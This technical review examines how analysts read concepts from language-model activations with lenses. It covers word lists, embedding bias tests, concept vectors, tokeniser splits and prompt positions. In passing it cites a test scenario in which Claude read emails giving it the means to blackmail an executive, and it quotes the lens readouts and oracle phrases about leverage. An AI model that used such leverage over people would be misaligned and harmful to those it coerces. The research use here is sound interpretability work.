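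The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that the country scores cause the answers. Both could depend on something more general, such as a sense that a name is French. The paper also reports that, in middle layers, the countries' scores predict the final answer better than the answers' own scores do. For calling codes, this compares 117 country predictors with nine answer predictors, so the countries have an advantage unrelated to reasoning. Running the same analysis with 117 unrelated words would show how much of the effect is specific to countries.

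The Jacobian lens has since shown a similar spread. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to count the characters in a line of 40, the lens showed "forty" in the middle layers alongside 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A word list containing only "forty" would have produced a hit but missed the model's uncertainty.

For the film prompt, an analyst could list many films and compare their probabilities. Suppose the lens gives "Nemo" a probability of 0.010, "Jaws" 0.004, and "Moana" and "Shrek" 0.003 each. "Nemo" then has half of the category's total, which is more informative than its rank of eighth in the whole vocabulary. The comparison also removes the effect of anything that raises all film titles equally, such as the word "film" in the prompt. It doesn't remove the advantage of sea films over others, so the list would need several films about the sea.

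### English words and other languages

An English word list seems natural for the film prompt, which is in English, but it may also be the right choice for a prompt in another language. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the English words for "long" and "longer", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "long".

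Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found the same tendency in ordinary text. They gave Llama-3, a model trained mostly on English, the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. At each layer, they compared the logit lens probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. Neither probability was better than chance in the early layers. The English token was clearly more probable from layer 17 to layer 31, and the Chinese token overtook it only after that.

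Which language's tokens are closest to a model's middle layers depends on the model's training. On English text, the middle layers of Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, were closer to Chinese tokens. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, was not clearly closer to any one language, and the closest tokens were often symbols with no obvious meaning. An English list might therefore work well on Llama-3, less well on Baichuan-2 and hardly at all on BLOOM.

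A list for the number eight should likewise include both "8" and "eight". Wu and colleagues found that when Llama-3 completed sums, it gave a numeral and its English name similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral dominated.

Nanda is cautious about the claim that models think in English. He expects the vectors for an English word and its translation to be similar, apart from a component that marks the language. English tokens may have longer vectors because they are more common. The lens could then show "big" because the activation fits both words and the longer English vector gets a higher score.

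The Baichuan-2 results show that there is nothing special about English itself, but they don't rule out an effect of vector length, because Chinese tokens are common in that model's training text and may have the longer vectors there. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by comparing the activations for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences using cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This is good evidence that the languages share a representation, but it doesn't show that the shared representation is English.

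The swap from "big" to "long" is harder to explain by vector length, because it changed Claude's answer as well as the ranking. But if the English and Chinese vectors are similar, swapping the English words also partly swaps the Chinese ones. For this reason, the replication on Qwen included the Chinese word as a baseline. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia report that the multilingual results held for both reading and swapping. Nanda concludes that the evidence suggests English is Claude's default, though he suspects Chinese models use a mixture. An analyst could reduce the remaining doubt by comparing each word's score with its average score on unrelated prompts.

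English-only lists can also miss concepts that have no single English token, such as those expressed by the Chinese phrase tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. But translating a list word by word doesn't always work. In mainland China, *Finding Nemo* is called 海底总动员, roughly "general mobilisation at the bottom of the sea", which has no word for "finding" or "Nemo". Its last three characters also appear in the Chinese title of *Toy Story*, so a list that accepted them could match the wrong film, as a list that accepted "Pixar" could.

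## What earlier studies of word lists and concept examples found

Researchers chose words to stand for concepts long before the Jacobian lens, and some measured how much the choice mattered. The closest precedent is work on social bias in word embeddings, where changing one word could reverse a result. Work on image models defines a concept by example pictures instead of words, and it had similar problems with the choice of examples.

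### Bias tests on word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear nearby. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors, so embeddings also pick up stereotypes from the training text. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to measure them. Its core formula compares a word w with two lists, X and Y:

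s(w, X, Y) = mean of cos(w, x) over X − mean of cos(w, y) over Y

Here cos is cosine similarity, and a positive result means that w is closer to the words in X. To compare two groups of words, such as science terms and arts terms, the full test adds up s within each group and takes the difference between the totals. It then reshuffles the words between the groups at random many times and measures how often this gives a larger difference.

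Suppose we score whether "clownfish" is closer to film words or sea words by subtracting its mean cosine with the sea words from its mean cosine with the film words. Its cosines are 0.10 with "film" and 0.40 with "cartoon", and 0.20 with "sea" and 0.50 with "reef". The score is 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10, so "clownfish" is closer to the sea words. Replacing "reef" with "ship", which has a cosine of 0.10, changes the score to 0.25 − 0.15 = +0.10, so "clownfish" is now closer to the film words.

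Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) produced reversals like this with real embeddings in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. They tested whether "bowtie" is more female than "corsage", using one word for each list. With "woman" and "masculine" as the two words, the difference was −0.071, which makes "bowtie" the less female of the two. Replacing "woman" with "girly" changed the difference to +0.054, which makes "bowtie" the more female.

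They chose these words to produce these results, and one-word lists are an extreme case. WEAT's effect size divides the difference between the groups by the standard deviation of the scores. With one word in each group, the standard deviation is always half the size of the difference, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. In one of their tests, "dog" and "cat" differed by only 0.001, but the effect size was still 2. The p-values are equally uninformative. There are only two ways to divide two words between two groups, so p is always 0 when the difference is positive and 0.5 when it is negative.

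Longer lists avoid this artefact, but word frequency can still distort their results. In the embeddings that Ethayarajh and colleagues studied, the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 1 and the same inner product, 2, with a male word and a female word. If the male word's vector has length 4 and the female word's has length 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, and WEAT gives a bias of 0.1 that comes entirely from frequency. Pairs like "man" and "woman" hide this problem because they are about equally common in most text, but "pleasant" and "unpleasant" words may differ in frequency.

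Word frequency seems to have produced one entire finding. A WEAT measure of anti-Black bias in text predicted regions' average scores on a psychological test of implicit bias. According to *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), how common a word is tends to be confounded with how positive it is in embeddings. The measure was therefore a noisy proxy for how rare the listed Black names were in the data.

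### Published lists for the same concept

Most researchers use longer lists, often taken from earlier papers. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias. Seven of the papers had reused someone else's words. Some lists already contained the association they were supposed to test. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so it would link housework to women in almost any text. In another case, the lists of Black and white surnames both included "Harris" and "Robinson".

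To measure the effect, Antoniak and Mimno compared each of six published word lists for "female" with the average vector of a list of unpleasant words, using embeddings trained on two sets of online book reviews. The six lists gave similar results for romance novels but widely varying results for history and biography. A scholar asking whether reviewers write more negatively about women in one genre could therefore get different answers from different lists. Part of this variation comes from a questionable list that began with "baker", "counselor", "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", which are mostly jobs and could apply to men. A reader could have spotted this problem by checking the words.

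How researchers pair words can also matter. In a common alternative to WEAT, they take pairs such as "man" and "woman", compute the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and look for a single direction that explains most of the differences. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a measure of this type and argue that swapping one pair for another would barely change it, provided all the pairs differ in roughly the same way. That condition doesn't always hold. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, the single dominant direction disappeared, but when they shuffled pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the best direction explained more of the variation than with the intended pairs.

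They also generated random lists of related nouns and found that a single direction explained less when the two lists were more alike (a correlation of −0.67). van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from scratch and reproduced most of the results, including the disagreement among the "female" lists. But they found this negative correlation only in newspaper and Wikipedia text. In the book reviews, the correlation was near zero or slightly positive, so similarity between lists is not a reliable warning that a single direction will explain little.

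### Concepts defined by examples

For an image model, an analyst can define "striped" with photographs of striped things. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned such examples into a direction called a concept activation vector. They ran the model on the striped photographs and on a set of random ones, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped side.

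The random photographs affect the direction as much as the striped ones. Suppose a toy layer has two numbers, one for stripes and one for animals, and all the striped examples are zebras and tigers with average activations of (2, 2). If the random photographs average (0, 0), the difference between the averages is (2, 2), which means "striped animal". If the analyst uses photographs of plain animals, which average (0, 2), the difference is (2, 0), which means "striped". (Kim and colleagues train a classifier, but some later methods use exactly this difference.)

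To find out whether the model uses stripes to recognise zebras, Kim and colleagues then test the vector with a method called TCAV. For each zebra photograph x, they calculate how the model's zebra score h would change if the activations moved slightly along the concept vector v:

S(x) = ∇h · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If 80 out of 100 are positive, the score is 0.8. A direction with no consistent effect should score about 0.5.

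A classifier will find some boundary even between two sets of random photographs, so a meaningless concept also gets a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows the average score differs from 0.5. A later version compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random photographs alone.

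Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the vector's variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The TCAV score may stay variable even when N is large, because it depends only on the sign of S, and a tiny change in the vector can flip that sign wherever S is close to zero. Averaging over several runs reduces this variation.

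These checks all use the same striped photographs. If the photographs all show animals, every run will have the same bias, and the concept can pass the test easily.

### Changing the examples, the layer and the position

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the example images in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. For one scene-recognition model, they built a set of concept vectors from each of two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, using 32 concepts labelled in both, such as "ceiling" and "box". The classifiers worked well on both collections, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

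The two image collections differ in what they show. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used a different method to label 123 individual neurons, 60 got very different labels with the two collections. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues kept the concept the same and varied the layer. They scored how well the layers agreed on whether a concept helps or hurts a class, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. The average was 0.868 for a standard photograph classifier and 0.841 for a small network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes. These averages are fairly high, but 14% of the scores for photographs and 23% for shapes were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed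 with the rest in those cases. For tigers, "striped" had a positive effect in the last layer tested and no clear effect in earlier ones, although the classifier could detect stripes in all of them.

Nicolson and colleagues also used the artificial images to control which concepts occurred together. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When everything red was a triangle and every triangle was red, the two vectors became almost identical. In an intermediate version, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour is irrelevant to that class. The model classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on red.

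The position of the concept in the example images also affected the scores. For the class "striped triangles on the left", a vector trained on stripes at the left of the image scored high, while one trained on stripes at the right often did no better than random vectors. The main evidence comes from convolutional networks, an older design for image models, and the evidence for transformers is preliminary.

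In a case study on skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues had difficulty choosing comparison images. With random images, classifiers for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks" were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they used images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. But vectors with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now often the most similar to each other, probably because they shared the same comparison images. They concluded that neither set of vectors could support an explanation of the model.

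### Steering vectors in language models

Work on language models suggests that different directions can have similar effects on behaviour. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen way. They usually compute it by taking the average activation on examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that don't. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), researchers built several vectors for each behaviour from the same 250 samples but with different prompts around them. The cosine similarities between vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered the model about equally well.

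This is possible because much of a vector may have no effect on the behaviour. Suppose a vector has three numbers and only the first affects the behaviour. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.2, but adding either one changes the behaviour by the same amount. The low similarities that Ramaswamy and colleagues found therefore don't prove that the two image collections would lead to opposite conclusions about the model. Their neuron-label results are stronger evidence because the conclusions themselves changed.

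*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern with seven types of prompt. Every type had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied a lot between inputs. The paper attributes the variation mainly to how the model represents each behaviour and argues that better training data would not solve it. Both experiments mostly changed the prompts, which is a smaller change than replacing one image collection with another, so they don't show that any reasonable set of examples would work.

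### Applying these results to lens readouts

Apart from the template lens, which builds each vector from examples, lenses have no training examples for each concept. Adding "Pixar" to a list therefore can't change the direction for "Nemo" or its rank, and there is no comparison set to choose. The general text used to fit the Jacobian lens could still matter, but it would affect the directions for all words, not only those on the list.

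A single word can matter more in a lens readout than in WEAT, though. WEAT averages over its lists, so in a list of eight words, replacing a cosine of 0.1 with one of 0.5 moves the average by only 0.05. Under the best-rank rule, one unsuitable word can turn a miss into a hit, however many good words are on the list. Scores that subtract a control group's probability, like the one for evaluation awareness, are differences between two word groups, as in WEAT, and their sign can depend on the words in either group.

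Something similar to the entanglement of "red" and "triangle" probably occurs in lenses. If a model's training text mentions clownfish mostly in connection with the film *Finding Nemo*, activations that make "clownfish" more likely may do the same for "Nemo". "Nemo" could then rank highly on a question about coral reefs, and removing ambiguous words from the list would not prevent this.

Using cosine similarity, as WEAT does, would remove the advantage that tokens with long vectors have in a lens's ranking, but it could favour tokens with short vectors instead.

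Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, which most lens studies already do. But keeping only the best layer hides any disagreement between layers, so an analyst should also report how many layers gave a hit.

Antoniak and Mimno recommend publishing every list in full and comparing it with alternatives. They couldn't find the complete list for one of the 18 papers they examined. An analyst using a lens can save the rankings and score a new list without running the model again. For the film prompt, comparing lists would mean reporting separate results for the title, the character names and the associated words.

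## How the tokeniser splits a concept's name

The word lists for the film prompt included "Nemo", "Marlin" and "Dory" as if each were a single token. Whether they are depends on how the model's tokeniser splits text, which limits what an analyst can look for with a lens.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models get their vocabulary from some version of byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters or bytes, finds the two items that most often appear side by side in a large sample of text, and merges them into a new item. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose.

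Suppose the sample contains "memo" five times, "demo" four times and "nemo" twice. The first two merges build "emo", which ends all three words. The next two build "memo" and then "demo". If the developers stop there, "memo" and "demo" are single tokens, but "nemo" is split into "n" and "emo". Real tokenisers split rarer names for the same reason, and the pieces may be unrelated to the name's meaning.

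Tokenisers usually cut English text at the spaces before merging anything, and they attach each space to the word after it. Each surface form of "Nemo" therefore gets its own token only if that form is common enough. The splits in this table are invented, with ␣ marking a space:

| Text | Illustrative tokens |
|---|---|
| ␣Nemo | ␣Nemo |
| Nemo | N + emo |
| ␣nemo | ␣n + emo |
| NEMO | N + EMO |

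With this tokeniser, an analyst who looks up "Nemo" without the space before it and keeps the first token would track "N", which could also begin many other names. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online tool for reading and editing a model's activations, tells users to enter one vocabulary token per field and to copy the ␣ mark with the word.

### Prompts that end in a space

The film prompt ends in "is", so the next word needs a leading space, and the model should predict "␣Andrew". If the analyst accidentally types a space after "is", many tokenisers turn that space into a separate token. The model should then predict "Andrew" without a leading space, because the prompt already contains it.

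Suppose the model gives "␣Andrew" a probability of 60% after the first prompt and "Andrew" 60% after the second. An analyst who tracks only "␣Andrew" would see its probability fall to almost zero, even though the model gives the same answer. The extra space may also make the model less accurate, since a separate space token before an ordinary word is rare in training text.

The expected form also changes after an opening quotation mark, a bracket or a line break, and at the start of a chatbot's reply. An analyst comparing prompts that end in different ways should therefore accept both forms or check which one fits each prompt.

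A final space in the prompt matters most in the late layers, where lens readouts mainly show the next token. In the middle layers, the model is not about to output "Nemo", so the space probably affects that word less. The Jacobian lens also averages over later outputs in ordinary text, where most words follow a space. If an analyst can track only one form of an intermediate, the form with a leading space is probably the better choice.

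### Combining a word's surface forms

Different forms of a word often rank highly together. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a direction in Claude's activations that represents numeric limits, and the top tokens included "limits", "Limit", "limit" and "lím". An analyst who wants one score for the word has to combine their scores.

Best rank and summed probability work for the forms of one word just as they do for a list of words. A third method uses the scores before the softmax, called logits. For n forms with logits z₁ to zₙ, the log-sum-exp is

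LSE = ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + ... + e^zₙ)

The softmax divides every exponential by the same total, Z, so the logarithm of the summed probability is the log-sum-exp (LSE) minus ln Z. At a single layer and position, summed probability and LSE therefore put words in the same order. The two measures can give different orders when an analyst compares layers or prompts, because Z changes.

Both methods favour words with more forms. If all n forms have the same logit z, then

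LSE = ln(n e^z) = z + ln n

If a word has six forms with equal scores, its summed probability is six times that of a word with one form at the same score, which adds ln 6, or 1.79, to the log probability. Using the best rank among a word's forms also favours words with more forms.

A control word should therefore have as many single-token forms as the word it is compared with. This is hard for a rare name, because byte-pair encoding gives common words more single-token forms. "Fish" might have six and "Nemo" only one.

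Subtracting ln n from the log-sum-exp exactly cancels the advantage of having n forms only when all the forms have equal logits. Suppose one of a word's six forms has a logit of 10 and the other five have logits of 0. The log-sum-exp is barely above 10, and subtracting ln 6 (about 1.79) leaves about 8.21. A control word with a single form at 10 would then score higher, even though the two words' best forms have the same logit.

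Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, average the logits across each word's written forms instead. They asked Llama and Qwen models whether each of 6,084 statements was true, and used the logit lens to track "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect" through the layers. Each average covered a word's title-case, upper-case and lower-case forms, with and without a leading space. They then trained a small classifier on the six averages at each layer to predict whether the statement was true.

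The classifier was 90.7% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B on topics left out of its training. A classifier that used all 4,096 numbers in the activation at the best layer reached 90.5%, and the model's own answers were 90.0% accurate. The six words therefore kept most of the useful information, at least when the model had to answer "True" or "False". The paper, which did not go through peer review, gives no results for using only one form of each word, so it is unclear how much the grouping helped.

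An average doesn't grow with the number of forms, but an unlikely form can pull it down. If six forms have logits of 10, 9, 4, 3, 2 and 2, their mean is 5 and their log-sum-exp is 10.3. A control word with one form at 6 would have a higher mean but a lower log-sum-exp. Lee and Yoshinaga describe their score as a probability mass, but averaging logits corresponds to the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is low if any form is very unlikely.

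For their graphs, Lee and Yoshinaga switch to the rank of each word's highest-scoring form. They find that affirmative words such as "True" rise earlier than negative ones even when the statement is false, and interpret this as a bias towards affirmation. Some of the difference could come from the tokeniser, because "TRUE" is more likely than "INCORRECT" to have its own token. Comparing words with equal numbers of forms would help separate the two explanations.

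### Tracking a name by its first piece

If no form of a name has its own token, an analyst can track the first piece, as Shalev and colleagues generally did for country names. The first piece is preferable to later ones because a model that splits "blackmail" has to output "black" first, and "mail" becomes likely only once "black" is in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues saw word fragments in a test scenario where Claude read emails that gave it the means to blackmail an executive. The top entries in the Jacobian lens were "black" and "ext", which is presumably the start of "extortion". On another prompt, where the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot". "Prompt injection" appears as two separate tokens, and the reader has to recognise that they belong together.

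A first piece can also belong to other names. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives the example of "black hole" and "black coffee". On a prompt about an object whose gravity traps light, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. An analyst who expects "black hole" would count this as a hit, but the same token could stand for the colour. For *Finding Nemo*, the first piece would be "Finding", which was the least specific word on the film lists.

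The same paper measures how well the first piece of a split word represents the whole word. The researchers took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models they studied, such as "airport", and split each in two, as in "air" and "port". Because each whole word also had its own token, they could compare the pieces' lens vectors with the whole word's. The first piece's vector was closer to the correct word's vector than to any of the other 499 in only 29% to 58% of cases, depending on the model.

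Averaging the vectors of the two pieces gave 23% to 67%, compared with 0.2% by chance, so the pieces carry information. The average did better than the first piece alone in four models and worse in Gemma-3-12B. Averaging also discards word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. Words like "airport" are a favourable case because both halves have a related meaning. Arbitrary pieces of a rare name would probably do worse.

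The first token of a concept's name may still be enough to identify the concept for someone who also has the prompt. When the researchers gave the models the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the name 89.9% of the time. But the prompts were written to describe the concept, so the description could have supplied much of the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the original activation contained the whole name.

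Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of name length on 126 multi-step prompts whose intermediates ranged from one to four tokens. They counted how often each intermediate reached the top ten. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token intermediates, but its success rate fell sharply as names got longer. Averaging its scores over a name's tokens did not help.

Swapping one intermediate concept for another in the activations along the Jacobian lens vectors changed the answer much less often for multi-token concepts (59 pairs) than for single-token concepts (53 pairs).

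The template lens, which has one vector for each whole word, found intermediates of every length at roughly the same rate. This suggests that the information was usually in the activations but the Jacobian lens had no suitable direction for reading it, rather than that the model had learned less about longer names, which are usually rarer.

### How models assemble words from pieces

Other evidence also suggests that models treat a word of several tokens as a unit. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the parts of an attention block that carry information between positions. They gave models text that repeated itself and ended in a word such as "waxwing", which the tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They looked for heads that made "ax" more likely before the model had reached "w" the second time.

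A head that copies one token at a time should raise only the next token, "w". Some heads also raised "ax", which suggests they were carrying the whole word. These heads tended to attend to the last piece of the word. Feucht and colleagues expected this because earlier papers, including *From Tokens to Words* by Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2025), indicate that models tend to store a word's meaning there.

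As a control, the researchers repeated the test with random tokens in place of the word. The largest effects of any head on the second random token were at most a third the size of those on the second token of a real name. The heads therefore seem to carry meaningful units rather than just any run of tokens.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the two kinds of head separately in Llama-2-7B. Without the whole-word heads, the model got worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token-by-token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly. The results were similar in two other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

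In the translation test, Feucht and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, so they removed pairs in which both words began with the same token. Otherwise, a model that copied the original word would have got credit for translating it. An analyst who tracks the first token of each concept's name can likewise leave out concepts whose first token appears in the prompt or begins the answer.

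### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens from about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they asked Claude to write short passages that didn't contain w but ended where it was the natural next word. The passages varied in topic and style. They then ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the final position to get a vector μ_w for each layer.

This average also contains whatever is common to all the passages, so they subtracted the overall mean, μ, and adjusted for how activations normally vary:

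t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Suppose a toy model has two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the passages for "Nemo" differ from the mean by (5, 2). Ignoring λ, the template is (0.05, 2). Its first entry is smaller, even though that coordinate differs by more, because a difference of 5 is unremarkable when the standard deviation is 10.

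Gurnee and colleagues justify the formula with a result called Stein's lemma. If activations x follow a normal distribution and g(x) is the probability that the next word is w, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is the average direction in which a small change makes w more likely, which is close to what the Jacobian lens computes. The right side averages the activations' differences from the mean, giving more weight to activations where w is likely. This average points in the same direction as the template when λ is negligible. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the two lenses are only approximately related.

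The template lens showed the whole word "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens had shown "black", and it put "photosynthesis" near the top where the Jacobian lens had shown "phot". It also let Gurnee and colleagues swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which the first pieces "tch" and "beeth" did not. Claude answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and "German" after they replaced the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one.

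Neither lens was consistently better on single-token intermediates. On the 126-prompt test, the template lens was slightly worse at readouts and somewhat better at swaps, but this pattern reversed on a separate set of 50 intermediates. Top-ten scores from the two lenses aren't quite comparable, because a random word has a 0.08% chance of reaching the top ten of a 12,700-word list and only a 0.007% chance in a vocabulary of 150,000.

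The template lens also has some of the tuned lens's faults. In early layers, it sometimes shows the answer before the intermediate. It is unreliable in the final layer too, where the next word reached the top ten only 67% of the time when it was in the lens's vocabulary.

Because templates come from examples, they can also have the same problem as image concepts such as "striped". Passages that lead naturally to "Nemo" would probably mention fish or the sea, even if their style varied, so the "Nemo" template might respond to any story about the sea. Adding passages about Jules Verne's Captain Nemo would not help much, since he also lives in the sea.

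The other main limitation is that someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tested a template lens with 38,400 entries on 2,400 prompts whose intermediates were several tokens long. The list contained only 25.7% of the intermediates, and the lens ranked 20% to 24% of the intermediates in the top ten, depending on the model. Adding the missing entries raised that rate to between 68% and 81%, so most of the failures came from gaps in the list.

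Their swaps worked much less well than those on Claude. In the five open models, exchanging templates moved the new answer into the top ten and the old one out in only 1% to 10% of trials. The models may differ, or this version of the template lens may be weaker. The researchers used it as a baseline for their own method, which succeeded in 16% to 59% of trials.

### Lenses that produce phrases

That method, Concept Lens, uses the model to generate its vocabulary. It takes high-ranking tokens from another lens, treats each as the possible first piece of a concept's name, and has the model complete the name using the prompt. It then inserts each completed name into a fixed text that continues with an unrelated sentence about Paris, and derives a vector for the concept from the activations in that sentence. It compares this vector with the activation the analyst wants to read.

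The correct concept reached the top ten on 36.6% of the 2,400 prompts when the Jacobian lens supplied the first pieces, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Failures usually occurred because the model never generated the right concept as a candidate. When the researchers supplied it, the success rate was between 80% and 99%. The model can generate a candidate from the prompt alone, so the final comparison with the activation is essential.

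The oracle lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed for Claude Haiku 4.5, generates its own phrases. They trained one model to convert any phrase into a template vector, then trained a second model, the oracle, to take an activation and propose phrases whose vectors could be added together to reconstruct it. On the blackmail emails, its phrases included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him".

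On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, after the same adjustment as in the template formula. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle is less likely to invent content than similar methods, because the model that converts phrases into vectors stays fixed while the oracle learns. But according to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, the oracle takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor for a single layer, compared with 20 to 30 hours for a template lens.

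Free-form phrases also bring back the problem of choosing which words count. "Personal leverage over him" fits blackmail, but it could also describe an ordinary negotiation.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took another approach, the Entity Lens, in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They trained one extra vector per layer that prompts the model to write out a name. To read an activation, they feed it to the model with this vector, and the model generates the name token by token.

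In a test on names in news text, the best models reproduced a name exactly from the activation at its last token in up to 65% of cases. Phi-2 reached 93% when it also had the original text to copy from. How often a name appeared in training text mattered more than its number of tokens.

The researchers also trained new vectors to recover random sequences of three tokens. Phi-2 recovered the sequence in only 9% of cases without the text and 19% with it. This supports Feucht and colleagues' finding that models process names differently from arbitrary sequences of tokens.

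Averaging was more useful for recovering names than for lens scores. When Morand and colleagues averaged the activations at all of a name's tokens, Phi-2 recovered more names than from the last token alone. At the embedding layer, before any processing, the recovery rate rose from 33% to 51%. However, the model sometimes put the tokens in the wrong order, writing "YALIT" for "ITALY". Averaging also made it harder to recover related facts, such as the country a landmark is in.

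These success rates are for names that were in the text, whereas "Finding Nemo" is not in the film prompt. Morand and colleagues give an example closer to the film case, the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", where the Entity Lens produced "Paris" at "City of Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark". But it generates only one name for each activation, with no ranking of alternatives, and it was trained to produce names whether or not the activation represents one.

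### Chinese phrase tokens in Qwen

Some phrases are single tokens in one model but not in another. Chinese has no spaces between words, so byte-pair encoding can merge a common phrase into one token. Qwen's vocabulary, for example, has one token for 什么意思 ("what does it mean") and another for 大概率 ("most likely"). In English, tokenisers usually split text at spaces before merging, which prevents this.

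Researchers who applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B found the Chinese tokens 什么意思 ("what does it mean") and 大概率 ("very likely") on English prompts. 什么意思 appeared on text with an unclear or hidden meaning, such as puns and lines of verse. In verse, it appeared just before words like "poem", and it mostly disappeared when the researchers added "A poem:" at the start. 大概率 often appeared on open-ended questions, before the model gave several possible answers. Steering the model away from these tokens made it miss puns or commit to a single answer, so the tokens seem to be related to what the model was doing.

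A model whose vocabulary lacked these tokens might process a pun in the same way, but the Jacobian lens could show only fragments such as "what" or "meaning". The researchers searched many kinds of text for other Qwen tokens that reveal how the model is processing a prompt, and found only a few. They suspect that more concepts about processing exist but have no single token.

A template lens could help test this. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lens files on Hugging Face, includes a template lens for Qwen 3.6 27B with 13,174 words and phrases, and a larger version with 13,731. Its entries include "ice cream", "New Zealand" and "what this means". An analyst could check whether "what this means" rises on the same puns as 什么意思, and then build the same entry for a model that has no token for the Chinese phrase.

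## Which token of the prompt is read

After choosing words and matching them to tokens, an analyst has to decide where in the prompt to look for them. A lens's rankings can differ completely between positions only a few words apart. Positions are also hard to compare across prompts, because the tenth token of one prompt may have a different role from the tenth token of another.

### What the film prompt could show at each word

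Each position in the prompt "The director of the film in which a clownfish searches for his son is" can hold only what the model has read so far, because attention runs only forwards. If each word is one token, "clownfish" is the ninth token, and at that point the model has not yet read about the search or the son. It could still guess *Finding Nemo*, since few films have a clownfish.

A hit at "clownfish" would be weak evidence, though, because a word can evoke related words before the model does anything else with the prompt. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read lists of comma-separated words. After "shark" alone, the Jacobian lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it showed mostly animal words. "Nemo" at "clownfish" could be the same kind of association.

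At "son", the thirteenth token, the model has processed the whole description but doesn't have to output the director's name yet, so the answer is less likely to obscure the title. This is probably the best place to look for "Nemo".

The model has to answer at "is". The middle layers at that token might show the film's title and the late layers "Andrew". But the title might never appear there, because the model could work out the director at "son" and attention could then carry only the director's name to "is". An analyst who didn't find the title at "is" therefore could not conclude that the model had answered without identifying the film.

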